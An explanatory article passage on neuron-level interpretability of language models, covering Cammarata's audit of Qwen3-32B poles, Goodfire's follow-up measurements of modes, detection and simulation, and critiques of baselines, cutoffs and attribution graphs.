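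The paper includes a similar demonstration using BERT, an older language model, with all its weights randomized. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and found activation patterns that correlated with whether the sentence was positive or negative. The usual statistical correction would probably remove these correlations. Results that clearly beat chance but not a random network are harder to catch, because they look sound until someone also analyses a random network.

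This suggests testing recursive generalization with a null comparison, which applies the same analysis to something that can't contain the pattern. A researcher could take the texts that activate one neuron and replace half of them with texts that activate another. People who didn't know which sets were genuine would then look for a chain of relations in each. If they found convincing chains just as often in the mixed sets, the chains wouldn't be evidence for recursive generalization.

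Another comparison uses random directions. The researcher mixes a layer's neurons in random proportions and looks for chains among the texts that activate the mixture most. Goh and colleagues reported an impression that single neurons were easier to interpret than random directions. Tigges and colleagues did run random-direction baselines in the follow-up paper to Cammarata's essay.

Such checks can take little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that 20 random draws are enough to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. If real neurons are no different from random ones, they have a 1 in 21 chance (about 4.8 percent) of scoring higher than all 20 draws.

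The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses, not test them. That exemption covers much of Cammarata's essay, which he presents as a working hypothesis, but not his conclusion that superposition was the wrong explanation, because that conclusion depends on the chains being real.

### What training history can settle

A null comparison could show that a neuron's roles are more closely related than expected by chance, but several chains might still fit them equally well. Training history can help researchers choose between these chains, which is why checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, are Cammarata's best answer to the objection. If someone made up a chain to connect roles they had already found, there is no reason to expect it to match the order in which the roles appeared. Three roles can appear in six orders, so a researcher who predicted the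 order would be right by luck about one time in six. Ten correct predictions in a row would be very hard to dismiss. But the researcher has to make each prediction before seeing the checkpoints, because someone who has already seen them can write a chain to fit.

Even a correct prediction could mislead, since networks tend to learn common patterns before rare ones. Every "diy" contains "iy", so "iy" is at least as common. The neuron might have learned "iy" first even if that had no influence on what it learned later.

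Changing the training would be a stronger test. Researchers could return to a checkpoint at which the neuron detected only "iy", remove "diy" from the remaining training text and continue training. If the same neuron still came to detect "do it yourself", it didn't need "diy" as a bridge. If the network learned to detect the phrase elsewhere, and removing an unrelated word didn't have the same effect, "diy" probably was the bridge.

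Cammarata's reported interventions mostly concern what neurons do after training. DeepTech深科技 describes AI agents that propose a function for a neuron, examine its connections and look for counterexamples. In one test of 200 randomly chosen neurons, agents used existing explanations to write texts that should activate each neuron, along with counterexamples that were similar in meaning but shouldn't activate it. Among the explanations the team could evaluate, 76 percent of the texts intended to activate a neuron did so strongly, compared with 11 percent of the counterexamples.

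This is good evidence that the explanations predict behaviour, which rules out many that only sound right. But an explanation can be accurate even if the roles it lists are unrelated. The neuron in Anthropic's small model that responded to both academic citations and Korean text might pass easily if its description listed everything that activates it. To test whether the roles are related, the agents would have to start with only a neuron's main role and pick out its offshoots from a list that also contained equally common decoys.

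Cammarata's checkpoints therefore address only part of the objection. They are the right kind of evidence, but in his summary he doesn't report how many neurons followed a chain he had predicted or include a comparison with shuffled examples.

### When the offshoots get in the way

A neuron whose roles are all related may still be hard to use. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that a neuron in a transformer adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. The "iy" neuron therefore adds the same vector for two letters as for a phrase about home repairs, and only the strength can differ. Telling the two apart may require information from other neurons.

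Offshoots can also cause false alarms. Suppose a neuron's main topic appears in one text in 10,000, while an offshoot appears in one in 1,000. Someone who treats every activation as a sign of the main topic will be wrong about ten times out of eleven. Counting only activations above a higher cutoff would help if the offshoots caused weaker ones. Cammarata gives the example of a Titanic neuron that responds weakly to steam engines and more general stories of voyages. But a higher cutoff could also miss a passing reference to the Titanic.

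Shone and Dunlap found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. False alarms from offshoots could help explain why the neurons usually did worse than the classifiers, but Shone and Dunlap don't establish this.

Recursive generalization is also in tension with Cammarata's definition of a clean network, which requires an organization that people can read directly. If only the training history shows how rapeseed led to broccoli, the neuron may be orderly, but nobody can read that order from the finished network. Many developers of open models publish only the final weights, so outsiders often can't check the history.

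## How readable did he find the neurons of large language models?

Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, counts poles instead of whole neurons because of how the model's neurons calculate their activations. This choice affects the result.

### Two sums and a multiplication

Each neuron in the bar detector took one weighted sum of its inputs. A neuron in Qwen3 takes two from the residual stream, called the gate (*g*) and the up value (*u*). It passes the gate through a function called SiLU and multiplies the result by the up value:

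*a* = SiLU(*g*) × *u*, where SiLU(*g*) = *g* / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

SiLU leaves a large positive gate almost unchanged and shrinks a large negative one to nearly zero. Unlike ReLU, it dips slightly below zero in between, to a minimum of about −0.28. *Prox* (2026) describes this design, SwiGLU, as the most widely used gated design, with Llama 3 and Mistral among the other models that use it.

The signs of the two sums can combine in four ways:

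| Gate | Up | SiLU(gate) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | +5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.7 |
| −3 | −2 | −0.14 | +0.3 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.14 | −0.3 |

The first two rows show the neuron's positive and negative poles. The third shows a double-negative activation, in which a negative gate and a negative up value multiply to give a weak positive activation. When the gate is negative, the activation stays small unless the up value is very large in magnitude, and reaching +5.7 would take an up value of about −20.

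A neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, so positive and negative activations push the model in opposite directions. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that promotes "John" in contexts about both John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it promotes the name by subtracting its vector. An automated description of what activates the neuron didn't mention "John".

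The two poles have opposite effects but don't need opposite inputs. When the gate is well above zero, the activation is close to *g* × *u*, which equals ((*g* + *u*)² − (*g* − *u*)²)/4. With a gate of 3 and an up value of 2, that is (25 − 1)/4 = 6, and with an up value of −2 it is (1 − 25)/4 = −6. A strong positive activation therefore needs a large *g* + *u*, and a strong negative one needs a large *g* − *u*. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that the directions for the sum and the difference are nearly at right angles. A researcher who knows what triggers one pole has therefore learned very little about what triggers the other, which is why Shabalin and Piotrowski also count each pole separately.

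Counting each pole separately makes neurons look cleaner. If one pole responds to recipes and the other to court rulings, Cammarata's count has two poles with one job each, while a count of whole neurons has one neuron with two unrelated jobs. If 90 percent of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles will have one main job in only 81 percent of neurons. Counting by pole still seems reasonable to me, because later layers can distinguish recipes from rulings by the sign of the activation, which they couldn't do if both raised it.

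A single pole can also combine two kinds of input, since an activation is positive when the gate and up values are both positive or both negative. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool that sorts a neuron's activations by all four sign combinations. One example is a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector promotes the word "again". The researchers could see no pattern in the cases where both values were positive, which included the word "door" and the end of "volcanoes". The cases where both were negative were easy to read, and the strongest came where "again" was a likely next word, such as after "once".

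Searching only for the largest positive activations would have missed the readable part of that neuron. Double-negative cases made up about 17 percent of the total, so they weren't a rare accident. This is only one neuron, chosen to demonstrate the tool, but it shows that a neuron's strongest activations don't always reveal its job.

### What the audit found

From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Fewer respond to only one thing. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. The model has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons with two poles each, or about 3.3 million poles, so about 65,000 to 130,000 would not yet be understood.

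In the sets of neurons he examined more closely, he judged that about 97 percent were not arbitrary mixtures, considering only strong activations. This happens to equal the sum of the first two groups, but the two figures measure different things, because a pole can be hard to understand without being arbitrary. He warns that these samples were relatively small. If he had checked 100 poles at random and found three arbitrary mixtures, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 8 percent.

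Cammarata seems to have had mixed feelings about publishing a number. He took it out of a draft, then restored it because early readers felt they lacked a reference point without it. He now calls it a broad pointer, though DeepTech深科技 made it the headline of its report the next day.

### Where does the Titanic neuron's job end?

The figure depends heavily on the cutoff below which the person counting ignores an activation. Suppose the *Titanic* neuron has activations of 6 to 10 for passages about the ship, 3 to 5 for other voyages, and 1 to 2 for steam engines. It would count as responding to one subject with a cutoff of 5.5, two related subjects with a cutoff of 2.5, and three with no cutoff.

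Researchers often set the cutoff as a percentile, for example by sampling from the 1 percent of tokens that activate the neuron most. This makes neurons for rare subjects look less interpretable than they are. If one token in 10,000 is about the *Titanic*, at most one in a hundred of the top 1 percent can be about the ship, so the neuron will seem to respond to a jumble of subjects no matter how cleanly it detects its own. A neuron for past-tense verbs would not have this problem, because those verbs are common.

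The cutoff could also be a fraction of the neuron's strongest activation, such as half. Cammarata is wary of imposing one standard on all neurons and would rather use each neuron's own range. He has a point about rare subjects, but if the cutoff can vary from neuron to neuron, the person choosing it can set it just above the activations that are hard to interpret. A rule could prevent this and still allow for differences between neurons, perhaps by including activations until they account for 90 percent of the neuron's effect on the model's output.

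Shabalin and Piotrowski found independent evidence that the cutoff matters. They compared neurons in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, with the features of a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that is trained to imitate an MLP layer. They measured how easily a judge could tell the texts that activate one unit from those that activate another. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features on the strongest activations, but their scores fell noticeably more than the features' scores when the texts came from the whole range of activations.

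Ignoring the weaker activations would be unjustified if the model relied on them. In the follow-up paper, Tigges and colleagues report that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are most extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This supports Cammarata's focus on strong activations, at least for typical neurons.

It is harder to decide by measurement what counts as "one thing". Some of the *Titanic* neuron's activations seemed unrelated to the ship until Cammarata noticed that the next word was often "boat". His tool had not shown this because it analyzed only the preceding text. For example, "She stepped off the jetty and into the" contains nothing about the *Titanic*, but it makes sense for a neuron that helps predict "boat" to be active there.

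This explains the activation, but it also changes the description, which now covers both a famous shipwreck and places where an ordinary boat is about to be mentioned. People might disagree about whether that is one job related to ships or two related jobs. They could also disagree about Cammarata's example, a neuron that responds to similar idioms in two languages. Such disagreements mostly move poles between the 90 percent with one job and the 7 percent with two related jobs, so the combined 97 percent should be more reliable than the 90, unless people also disagree about whether two jobs are related.

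### The same neurons, seven years later

In 2023, OpenAI's project found about 1.7 percent of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable, and the median neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model scored zero. The audit's results look like a reversal, but DeepTech深科技 rightly points out that its 90 percent can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 1.7 percent, because the models, tools and criteria all differ.

OpenAI tested how well GPT-4's descriptions of neurons predicted their activations, while Cammarata's audit counts the jobs each pole has. A neuron with two unrelated jobs could pass OpenAI's test if its description mentioned both. The units also differ, because GPT-2 XL has no gates and its neurons' activations can go only slightly below zero, so each neuron has in effect a single pole.

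Anthropic's zero is a median, so nearly half of the neurons could still have been clear. In earlier work published in Transformer Circuits Thread, the online journal of Anthropic's interpretability team, people judged neurons in blinded experiments and quickly found a clear explanation for 35 percent of the ordinary ones. Both results could be true of the same network, so either figure alone could give a misleading impression of how readable its neurons are.

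Comparing results for the same model is fairer. A re-examination of GPT-2 XL with newer tools reportedly found about 70 percent of its neurons readable, or about 215,000, compared with roughly 5,200 in 2023. The model's weights have not changed since OpenAI released it in 2019, so none of this increase can come from neurons becoming cleaner.

If the 70 and 90 percent figures rest on similar criteria, better tools and looser criteria explain most of the increase from 1.7 to 90 percent, and newer models explain about 20 percentage points. This fits Cammarata's view that researchers had misjudged networks that were already fairly clean better than it fits the idea that modern language models are different in kind from those that discouraged the field.

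However, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from better tools and how much from more generous criteria. Scoring the new descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons as OpenAI did in 2023 would test this directly. If the share of neurons with high scores rises from 1.7 percent to about 70 percent, the descriptions have improved, but if it barely changes, most of the gain comes from the new criteria.

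### What should you do with a found wallet?

Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. He also found little difference between dense models, which use all their neurons on every token, and mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many separate MLP blocks. In the essay, he left the details to the follow-up paper, but its main results are for another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

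The best-known example for Kimi K3 is an attribution graph of how the model answers a question about what to do with a found wallet. An attribution graph maps one response. Its nodes are the input, the neurons active on particular tokens, and the word the model produced. Its arrows show how much each node raised or lowered another.

The arithmetic behind an arrow is simple, at least between two neurons on the same token. Suppose an earlier neuron has an activation of 4, and each unit of its output vector adds 0.5 to a later neuron's gate. The earlier neuron then contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2. If the later neuron's gate is 3, two thirds of it came from there. (Real models also rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it, which the calculation has to take into account.)

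The multiplication inside the later neuron makes it harder to assign credit. Its activation is 5.7 when the gate is 3 and the up value is 2. Removing whatever produced either the gate or the up value drops the activation to zero. Each seems responsible for all 5.7, so the two shares add up to 11.4, twice the actual activation. A method for building graphs therefore needs a rule for dividing the credit, and two reasonable rules can give arrows of different thickness.

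A graph for the wallet question might link neurons for lost property to neurons for identity documents, and those to neurons that promote "return" or "police". If the labels are accurate, the graph would be a readable account of how the model arrived at its advice, even though many researchers had considered models of that size too large to interpret. It would not establish what the model would do as an agent that came across someone else's money, since people who would keep the wallet also know what advice they are supposed to give.

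A complete graph would be far too large to read, so someone also has to decide what to leave out. For one of their own graphs, Shabalin and Piotrowski provoked signs of distress in Gemma 3 27B with impossible arithmetic puzzles and a user who kept rejecting its answers, then looked for neurons that contributed to those signs. They had a language model keep only the candidates clearly related to apology or distress. The graph is good evidence that such neurons contributed, but it can't show how much other neurons did, because those were filtered out.

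They also measured how much of the prompt's influence on the answer passes through the units in a graph rather than through a remainder that the graph doesn't explain. A graph that includes every neuron accounts for all of this influence. With only 10 to 100 units per token, neurons captured less of it than the transcoders in Google's Gemma Scope collection, but at least as much as another type of transcoder. A neuron graph small enough to read may therefore omit more than the best alternatives do.

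Readable neurons don't guarantee a fully readable graph. If 3 percent of poles are not understood, a graph with 100 nodes will contain three of them on average, and one of those might matter a great deal. Cammarata expects this problem to shrink over time, because researchers can use the neurons they understand to work out neighbouring ones. According to DeepTech深科技, his team has had AI agents check as many as 100,000 attribution graphs. That is enough to see whether a common neuron plays the same role consistently, but a neuron active in one prompt in 10,000 would appear only about ten times.

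The largest omission is attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. MLP neurons process each token separately, so they can't do this. Suppose a user writes, "I found a wallet with a driving licence inside. What should I do?" For the licence to affect the answer, attention has to carry information about it to the position where the model is writing. Attention gives each earlier token a weight and copies information from it in proportion to that weight.

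Attribution graphs usually take these weights as given. If attention puts a weight of 0.6 on "licence", the graph can show that a neuron active on that word helped to produce "return it to the owner", but not why the weight was 0.6 rather than 0.1. Yet picking out the licence as the relevant detail may be the most important step in the answer, and a researcher could correctly label every neuron in the graph without knowing how the model did it.

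## What did the follow-up paper measure?

Cammarata's audit depended on judging how many jobs each pole had. On 10 November 2026, less than four weeks after the essay, Tigges, Cammarata and three others, all at Goodfire, published a study that relied more on measurement. They examined the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and put an atlas of neurons online.

The follow-up paper began with three results that would have shown that studying neurons was hopeless. Single neurons might rarely have an identifiable function, so that only groups or directions made sense. Each neuron might reach extreme values on inputs too varied for any short description. Or the descriptions might be too vague to predict when a neuron is active and how strongly. These are worst cases, so a network could avoid all three and still be hard to interpret.

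### Switching off nine activations in ten

In each layer, a router selects MLP blocks, called experts, for each token, and the selected experts have 4,096 neurons in total. According to inneratom-ai, Goodfire kept the 320 strongest activations in each layer for each token and set the other 3,776 to zero. Removing this 92.2 percent of the activations raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent.

The loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token, it is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50 percent gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1 percent gives 4.6. If the average loss is 2.0, the typical probability for the right token is 13.5 percent. A 2.9 percent rise would take the loss to 2.058 and the typical probability to 12.8 percent, which is a small change for such a large cut.

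A small rise in loss can matter more than it seems, though. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. He preferred to ask how much less training compute would produce a model with the higher loss. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, of which 1.7 is unavoidable because no model can predict text perfectly, and each doubling of compute removes 10 percent of the rest. A 2.9 percent rise in total loss would increase the avoidable part from 0.3 to 0.358, and a model with that loss would have needed only about a third of the compute. These numbers are invented, and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replied to Bushnaq that the right curve relating loss to compute is usually hard to find. Depending on that curve, a 2.9 percent rise could be trivial or equivalent to a fairly large cut in training compute.

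The result still compares well with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of 2024 at a single layer usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Goodfire's cut probably did less harm, even though it applied to every layer. But the comparison favors neurons, because those SAEs had to reconstruct everything in the residual stream, while Goodfire's test removed only part of what the MLP layers add to it and left attention alone.

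It also did not prune the shared expert, an MLP block that is active on every token. When inneratom-ai included this block, the share of active neurons that Goodfire had kept rose from 7.8 to about 18 percent. These percentages imply that the shared expert has roughly 500 neurons in each layer, all of which stayed on. But when inneratom-ai ranked the shared neurons together with the others, the model needed only 12 percent of the total to stay within the same rise in loss, so the correction weakens the headline figure but doesn't overturn it.

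The test ranks neurons by activation, so it may overestimate how many of them matter. A neuron's effect on the residual stream is its activation multiplied by the length of its output vector. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a vector of length 3 has an effect of 6, twice that of a neuron with an activation of 3 and a vector of length 1, but the test would drop the neuron with the larger effect first.

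Even so, 320 neurons per layer is a lot to read. In a model with 40 layers, that is 12,800 neurons for every token. The test shows that a researcher can ignore most neurons at any given moment, but it provides no evidence about whether the remaining ones are interpretable.

### Weak activations that reasoning needs

An average can also hide damage to a few tokens. If the whole 0.058 rise in the earlier example came from one token in a hundred, the loss on those tokens would rise by 5.8, and the model would give each about 1/330 of its former probability. Most text would be unaffected, but a calculation that depended on one of those tokens would probably go wrong.

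Long reasoning is especially vulnerable because one bad step can spoil everything after it. If the cut added a 1 percent chance of a serious error at each step, a 200-step chain would avoid such errors only about 13 percent of the time.

Reasoning evidently suffered, because Tigges and colleagues later restored it with double-negative activations, where the gate and up values are both negative. These activations are nearly always weak, so a test that keeps only the strongest activations discards almost all of them, regardless of how much they contribute.

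Weak activations can matter if there are enough of them. Five hundred activations of 0.1 have as much effect as five activations of 10 if they all push the model in the same direction. A few weak activations might also matter if they supply something that no strong one does.

*Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* provides separate evidence that negative values serve specific functions. The researchers took a small, selected set of neurons and set their values to zero only where the input to the activation function was negative. The model became much worse at two tests of grammar. Doing the same to many more neurons outside the set left its grammar largely intact, even when the researchers chose those neurons to worsen overall prediction by the same amount. Zeroing this second group did more damage on tests unrelated to grammar. Two cuts with the same effect on average prediction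 therefore damaged different abilities, which is a good reason not to judge Goodfire's cut by its loss alone.

Tigges and colleagues conclude that the model depends more on stronger activations, which they can also describe more precisely. This is probably true of typical neurons, but double negatives look like an important exception. If double negatives are weak and reasoning depends on them, describing only a neuron's strong activations could leave out part of what the neuron does for reasoning, which would be a serious omission in a model people use mainly because it can reason.

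### The comma neuron that was about Colorado

One neuron in the study first looked like a polysemantic comma neuron and turned out to be about Colorado. The confusion probably arose because Americans put a comma between a city and its state. In "Boulder, Colorado", the model has to predict "Colorado" at the comma, so a neuron that helps with that prediction should be active there, and on the commas after "Denver" and "Aspen". Someone who looked only at the active tokens would see a lot of commas and no obvious rule for which ones activated the neuron.

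Tigges and colleagues avoid this problem by focusing mainly on what a neuron does in the network, and only secondarily on how similar the texts that activate it are. For a given activation, they trace which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used the result. They call this small piece of the network a subcircuit. They then identify each subcircuit's function and cluster the subcircuits into modes, which are sets of activations that serve the same function.

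A simplified version of the clustering, with invented numbers, might record how much three kinds of earlier neuron contributed each time the Colorado neuron was active:

| Text | Cities | Mountains | Storms |
|---|---|---|---|
| An address in Denver | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| A ski trip to Aspen | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| A tornado warning | 0 | 0.2 | 0.98 |

Multiplying the matching numbers in two rows and adding the results gives a measure of how similar the rows are. The first two rows score 0.96, while the tornado warning scores 0.12 against the address and 0.16 against the ski trip. With a cutoff of 0.5, the neuron has two modes, one for Colorado and one for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues found both modes in the real neuron, though the tornado mode was rare.

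The method still requires judgement. Someone has to choose the cutoff, and 0.97 would give three modes while 0.1 would give one. Someone also has to decide how much the inputs and outputs should count. The Llama neuron that promotes "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel has one mode if only its effect matters, but perhaps two if the clustering also takes account of what activates it. Still, a researcher can write these choices down and apply them to every neuron in the same way, which is harder to do with a decision about whether two topics are related.

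Tigges and colleagues conclude that the majority of neurons have either a single mode or one mode that is "overwhelmingly causally significant", and that the others have a small number of modes. This supports Cammarata's general picture, but "the majority" is a looser claim than his 90 percent. The measures also differ, because he checked whether a pole had one main job, whereas a mode count weights each function by its effect on the model.

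That weighting can make a rare function count for almost nothing. Suppose the Colorado neuron is active 200 times, 199 for Colorado and once for a tornado, with the same effect each time. The Colorado mode then has 99.5 percent of the total effect, so the neuron counts as having one dominant mode, even though the tornado mode accounts for all of the neuron's effect in the passage about the tornado.

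The neuron adds the same vector to the residual stream in both modes, so the model also needs a way to distinguish them. It could combine the neuron with others. Suppose the Colorado neuron has an activation of 5 in two passages, and a storm neuron has an activation of 4 in only one of them. A later neuron for tornadoes might multiply the Colorado activation by 0.4, add the storm activation and subtract a threshold of 3. Its activation would be 2 + 4 − 3 = 3 in the passage with a storm, and zero in the other, where 2 − 3 is negative. A neuron for Denver could instead subtract the storm activation, so that it would be active only in the passage without a storm.

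This helps people who read circuits, because a neuron with two modes needn't make the rest of the circuit ambiguous. But reading neurons one at a time isn't always enough, because a reader must also look at the Colorado neuron's neighbours to know which meaning it has in a passage.

### Few modes or many pieces?

*DUNE* (2026) describes another method, which splits polysemantic neurons into subunits without making the model's predictions worse. In one layer of Gemma 3 270M-IT, a very small Google model, the method divided three neurons into 24, 19 and 24 subunits. One neuron responded to both web-page styling and conversational prose, another to chemistry, biology and software, and the third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. The subunits the researchers examined responded to narrower patterns, such as music releases, cell biology and sports scores.

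This doesn't contradict Goodfire's result. The Gemma model is about 130 times smaller than the Qwen model, so its neurons may well have to do more. The researchers displayed three neurons to illustrate the method and examined only 18 of the 67 subunits. The number of subunits also depends on how finely a method divides a neuron. "Sports scores" could count as a separate function or as one of several kinds of text in which the neuron does the same thing. One method finds a few parts in a typical neuron and another finds about 20 in its examples, so researchers can't treat either number as a fixed property of neurons.

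Tigges and colleagues also compared neurons with random directions, to check whether their clustering method would find one dominant mode in anything. They then describe neurons as atomic units of computation.

Random directions are a fairly weak baseline, however. If four neurons each have one function, a direction that mixes them equally will have four, so neurons should outperform random directions even if they are only moderately interpretable. That result would show that neurons function differently in the network from arbitrary mixtures. To show that neurons are the best units to study, Goodfire would also have to show that they outperform carefully chosen directions, such as those from SAEs or transcoders.

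### What can someone do with a description?

A researcher who knows what a neuron does should be able to write a description that lets somebody else predict its behaviour. Goodfire had AI agents run experiments on the neurons and write these descriptions. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, January 2026) had already proposed a system of several agents, arguing that methods that explain a neuron in a single pass struggle when it responds to several concepts.

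In Goodfire's detection test, a judge model received a description of a neuron and a passage of text, and predicted whether the neuron would be active in that passage. The judge was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.

*Sparse Transformer (2026)* used GPT-4o mini to describe 100 randomly chosen neurons from their strongest activations, then to classify 20 new examples with each description, half of which activated the neuron. In a model built to use few neurons at a time, the average accuracy was 0.866, which was 43 percent better than in an ordinary model with the same loss. The ordinary model must have scored about 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

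Goodfire's 95 percent is much higher, and it comes from a model that wasn't designed to be readable. But Goodfire's agents could experiment on each neuron, while GPT-4o mini only read examples, and the passages may have been chosen differently in the two tests. The gap could come from better descriptions as much as from cleaner neurons.

Random text also makes the test easy, so a description that is too broad can still score well. Suppose a description says that the Colorado neuron responds to the American West, and 2 percent of random passages are about the West. The judge will accept every passage about Colorado and wrongly accept 2 percent of the others, so with equal numbers of each it will be right 99 percent of the time. If the other passages are all about Utah and Wyoming, the judge will accept all of them too and be right only half the time.

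The essay's agents had used a harder contrast, with counterexamples close in meaning to the texts that should activate a neuron. With equal numbers of both kinds of text, their results would correspond to 82.5 percent accuracy. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the agents were writing passages rather than classifying existing ones, but the lower figure is probably a better guide to how precise such descriptions are.

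Rare modes would hardly affect the detection score. If the tornado mode caused one in 200 of the Colorado neuron's activations, a random sample of 10 activating passages would have a 95 percent chance of including none about tornadoes, so a description that never mentioned them would usually get a perfect score.

A description can also predict a neuron's responses accurately when the neuron has more than one function. *DUNE* describes a neuron that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, and that neuron had an automated interpretability score of 0.93 before the method split it. Goodfire's 95 percent is therefore evidence that short descriptions can predict how neurons respond, but only indirect evidence that each neuron has one function.

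A detector would also have to work on ordinary text, where most neurons are rarely active. Suppose one passage in 1,000 activates a neuron, and the judge correctly labels 95 percent of the passages that activate it and 95 percent of those that don't. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would pick out 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, along with 4,995 that don't. Fewer than 2 percent of the passages it picked would activate the neuron.

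### Replacing the neuron with a prediction

The simulation test is more demanding, because it checks whether a description captures the neuron activity that the model's performance depends on. The judge reads the description and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The researchers switch off the real neuron, which makes the model perform worse, and then substitute the predicted activations. If the predictions are good, the model's performance should recover.

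In Goodfire's test, the predictions repaired 73 percent of the damage that restoring a neuron's real strong activations would repair. Suppose that switching off a neuron raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and that restoring its real strong activations would lower it to 2.002. The most the predictions could repair is then 0.008. Repairing 73 percent of that lowers the loss to about 2.0042, and so repairs 58 percent of the full damage. This limit is reasonable, since a description of strong activations shouldn't be penalized for missing weak ones. But it means that 73 percent is a share of the effect of the strong activations, not of the neuron's whole effect.

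Goodfire's test improves on OpenAI's 2023 correlation score, which ignored how a neuron affected the model. In the new test, an error counts much more on a token where the model depends on the neuron than on an unimportant token.

Scores of this kind need a careful baseline. In the discussion of Bushnaq's post, a commenter called leogao warned that comparing a replacement with a model part set to zero gives "misleadingly big numbers". If a neuron's activation is usually close to 1, setting it to zero harms the model on nearly every token. Predicting 1 every time would repair most of that harm, even without knowing what the neuron responds to. This should be a smaller problem for neurons that are usually near zero. Comparing the simulation with a constant prediction would show how much of the 73 percent comes from the description.

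The follow-up paper also simulated one neuron at a time, leaving the rest of the real model in place. If researchers replaced hundreds of neurons with simulations at once, later neurons would receive slightly wrong inputs, and the errors could build up or partly cancel. An account of the whole network would have to work despite these errors, so good scores for individual neurons are only a first step towards one.

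In Goodfire's last test, a model used the descriptions to write new passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. That is hard to do by luck, and it shows that the descriptions identify something that drives the neurons. The method resembles feature visualization in image models, but has the advantage of starting from an explanation a person can read.

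It also has the same limitation, because it searches for the highest activation. A passage full of Colorado towns might produce the Colorado neuron's highest activation without revealing anything about how it responds to tornadoes. An imprecise description, such as "American ski resorts", could also produce an extreme activation, even though it describes the neuron poorly.

### Which model, and which texts?

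Goodfire tested its methods on only one model, the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and might get worse results from a dense model such as Qwen3-32B, which Cammarata audited. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026) compared neurons in the two kinds of model by using small groups of them to detect chosen concepts. They found that expert neurons were consistently less polysemantic, and that the gap widened as routers used a smaller share of the experts. Cammarata says the two kinds of model seem roughly similar, but he bases this on preliminary audits that didn't use the new tests.

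The choice of texts could matter as much as the choice of model. testingthewaters praised the paper but asked which prompts and documents its results came from, because an explanation is most useful if it still works in unfamiliar situations. Their suggested tests include strings of random words, odd tokens that make models misbehave, system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Neurons that look tidy on ordinary web pages might be active in strange combinations on any of these.

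Another suggestion is to invent a small random system whose hidden state changes at each step, show the model a list of recent observations, and ask it to predict the next one. The model can't have memorized the rule, so it has to work it out from the prompt. Descriptions such as "numbers in a list" or "repeated patterns" might correctly predict every active neuron without explaining how the model found the rule. For cases like this, testingthewaters proposes judging an explanation by whether it helps someone predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone would.

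## Do other groups' experiments agree?

Cammarata's audit and the follow-up paper both came from Goodfire, so evidence from elsewhere is especially useful. Researchers at Transluce, two researchers at Anthropic and inneratom-ai have all run experiments on the neurons of open language models. Their results bear on Cammarata's claims that most neurons have one main job and that researchers can study a network without first training a second model. Because none of them studied image models or watched neurons develop during training, their results don't help settle what the cat-and-car neuron detects or whether recursive generalization is real.

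### A circuit for "is" and "are"

inneratom-ai credits researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, with showing in November 2025, eleven months before the essay, that circuits made of neurons can be both small and accurate. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on subject-verb agreement. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, reads the start of a sentence, such as "The parents", and should prefer "are" to "is". Some sentences have a second noun between the subject and its verb. After "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb has to agree with "athlete", although "managers" is closer.

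The researchers used four sentence patterns. For each, they used 300 pairs of sentences to pick out the important neurons and another 40 pairs for testing. Each pair had one sentence with a singular subject and one with a plural subject. The researchers measured the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one.

To test a circuit, they set every neuron outside it to its average activation and measured how much of this difference remained. Suppose the difference is 4 in the intact model and 0 when every neuron is at its average. If the circuit alone gives 3.6, its faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. They also did the reverse, setting only the circuit's neurons to their averages. If the difference then falls to 0.2, the circuit's completeness is 0.2/4 = 0.05. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. A high completeness score means that neurons outside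 the circuit can do the same job.

About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons came close to perfect on both. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did no better for a circuit of the same size. This was surprising because earlier comparisons had found that neuron circuits were much larger than SAE circuits.

### Measuring the right numbers

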